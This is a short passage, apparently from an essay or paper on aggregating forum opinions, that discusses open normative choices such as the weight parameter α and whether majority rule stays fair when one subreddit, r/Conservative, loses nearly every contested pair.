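Other disputes would remain even with perfect data, including what value α should take, how much support makes a view reasonable, and whether a forum of parents may set the terms for advice about children. Facts still matter to these choices. The usual defence of majority rule assumes that people take turns at losing, and a developer who keeps the subreddit names can check whether they do. If r/Conservative loses nearly every contested pair, on pensions and parenting as well as politics, that defence doesn't apply to it.
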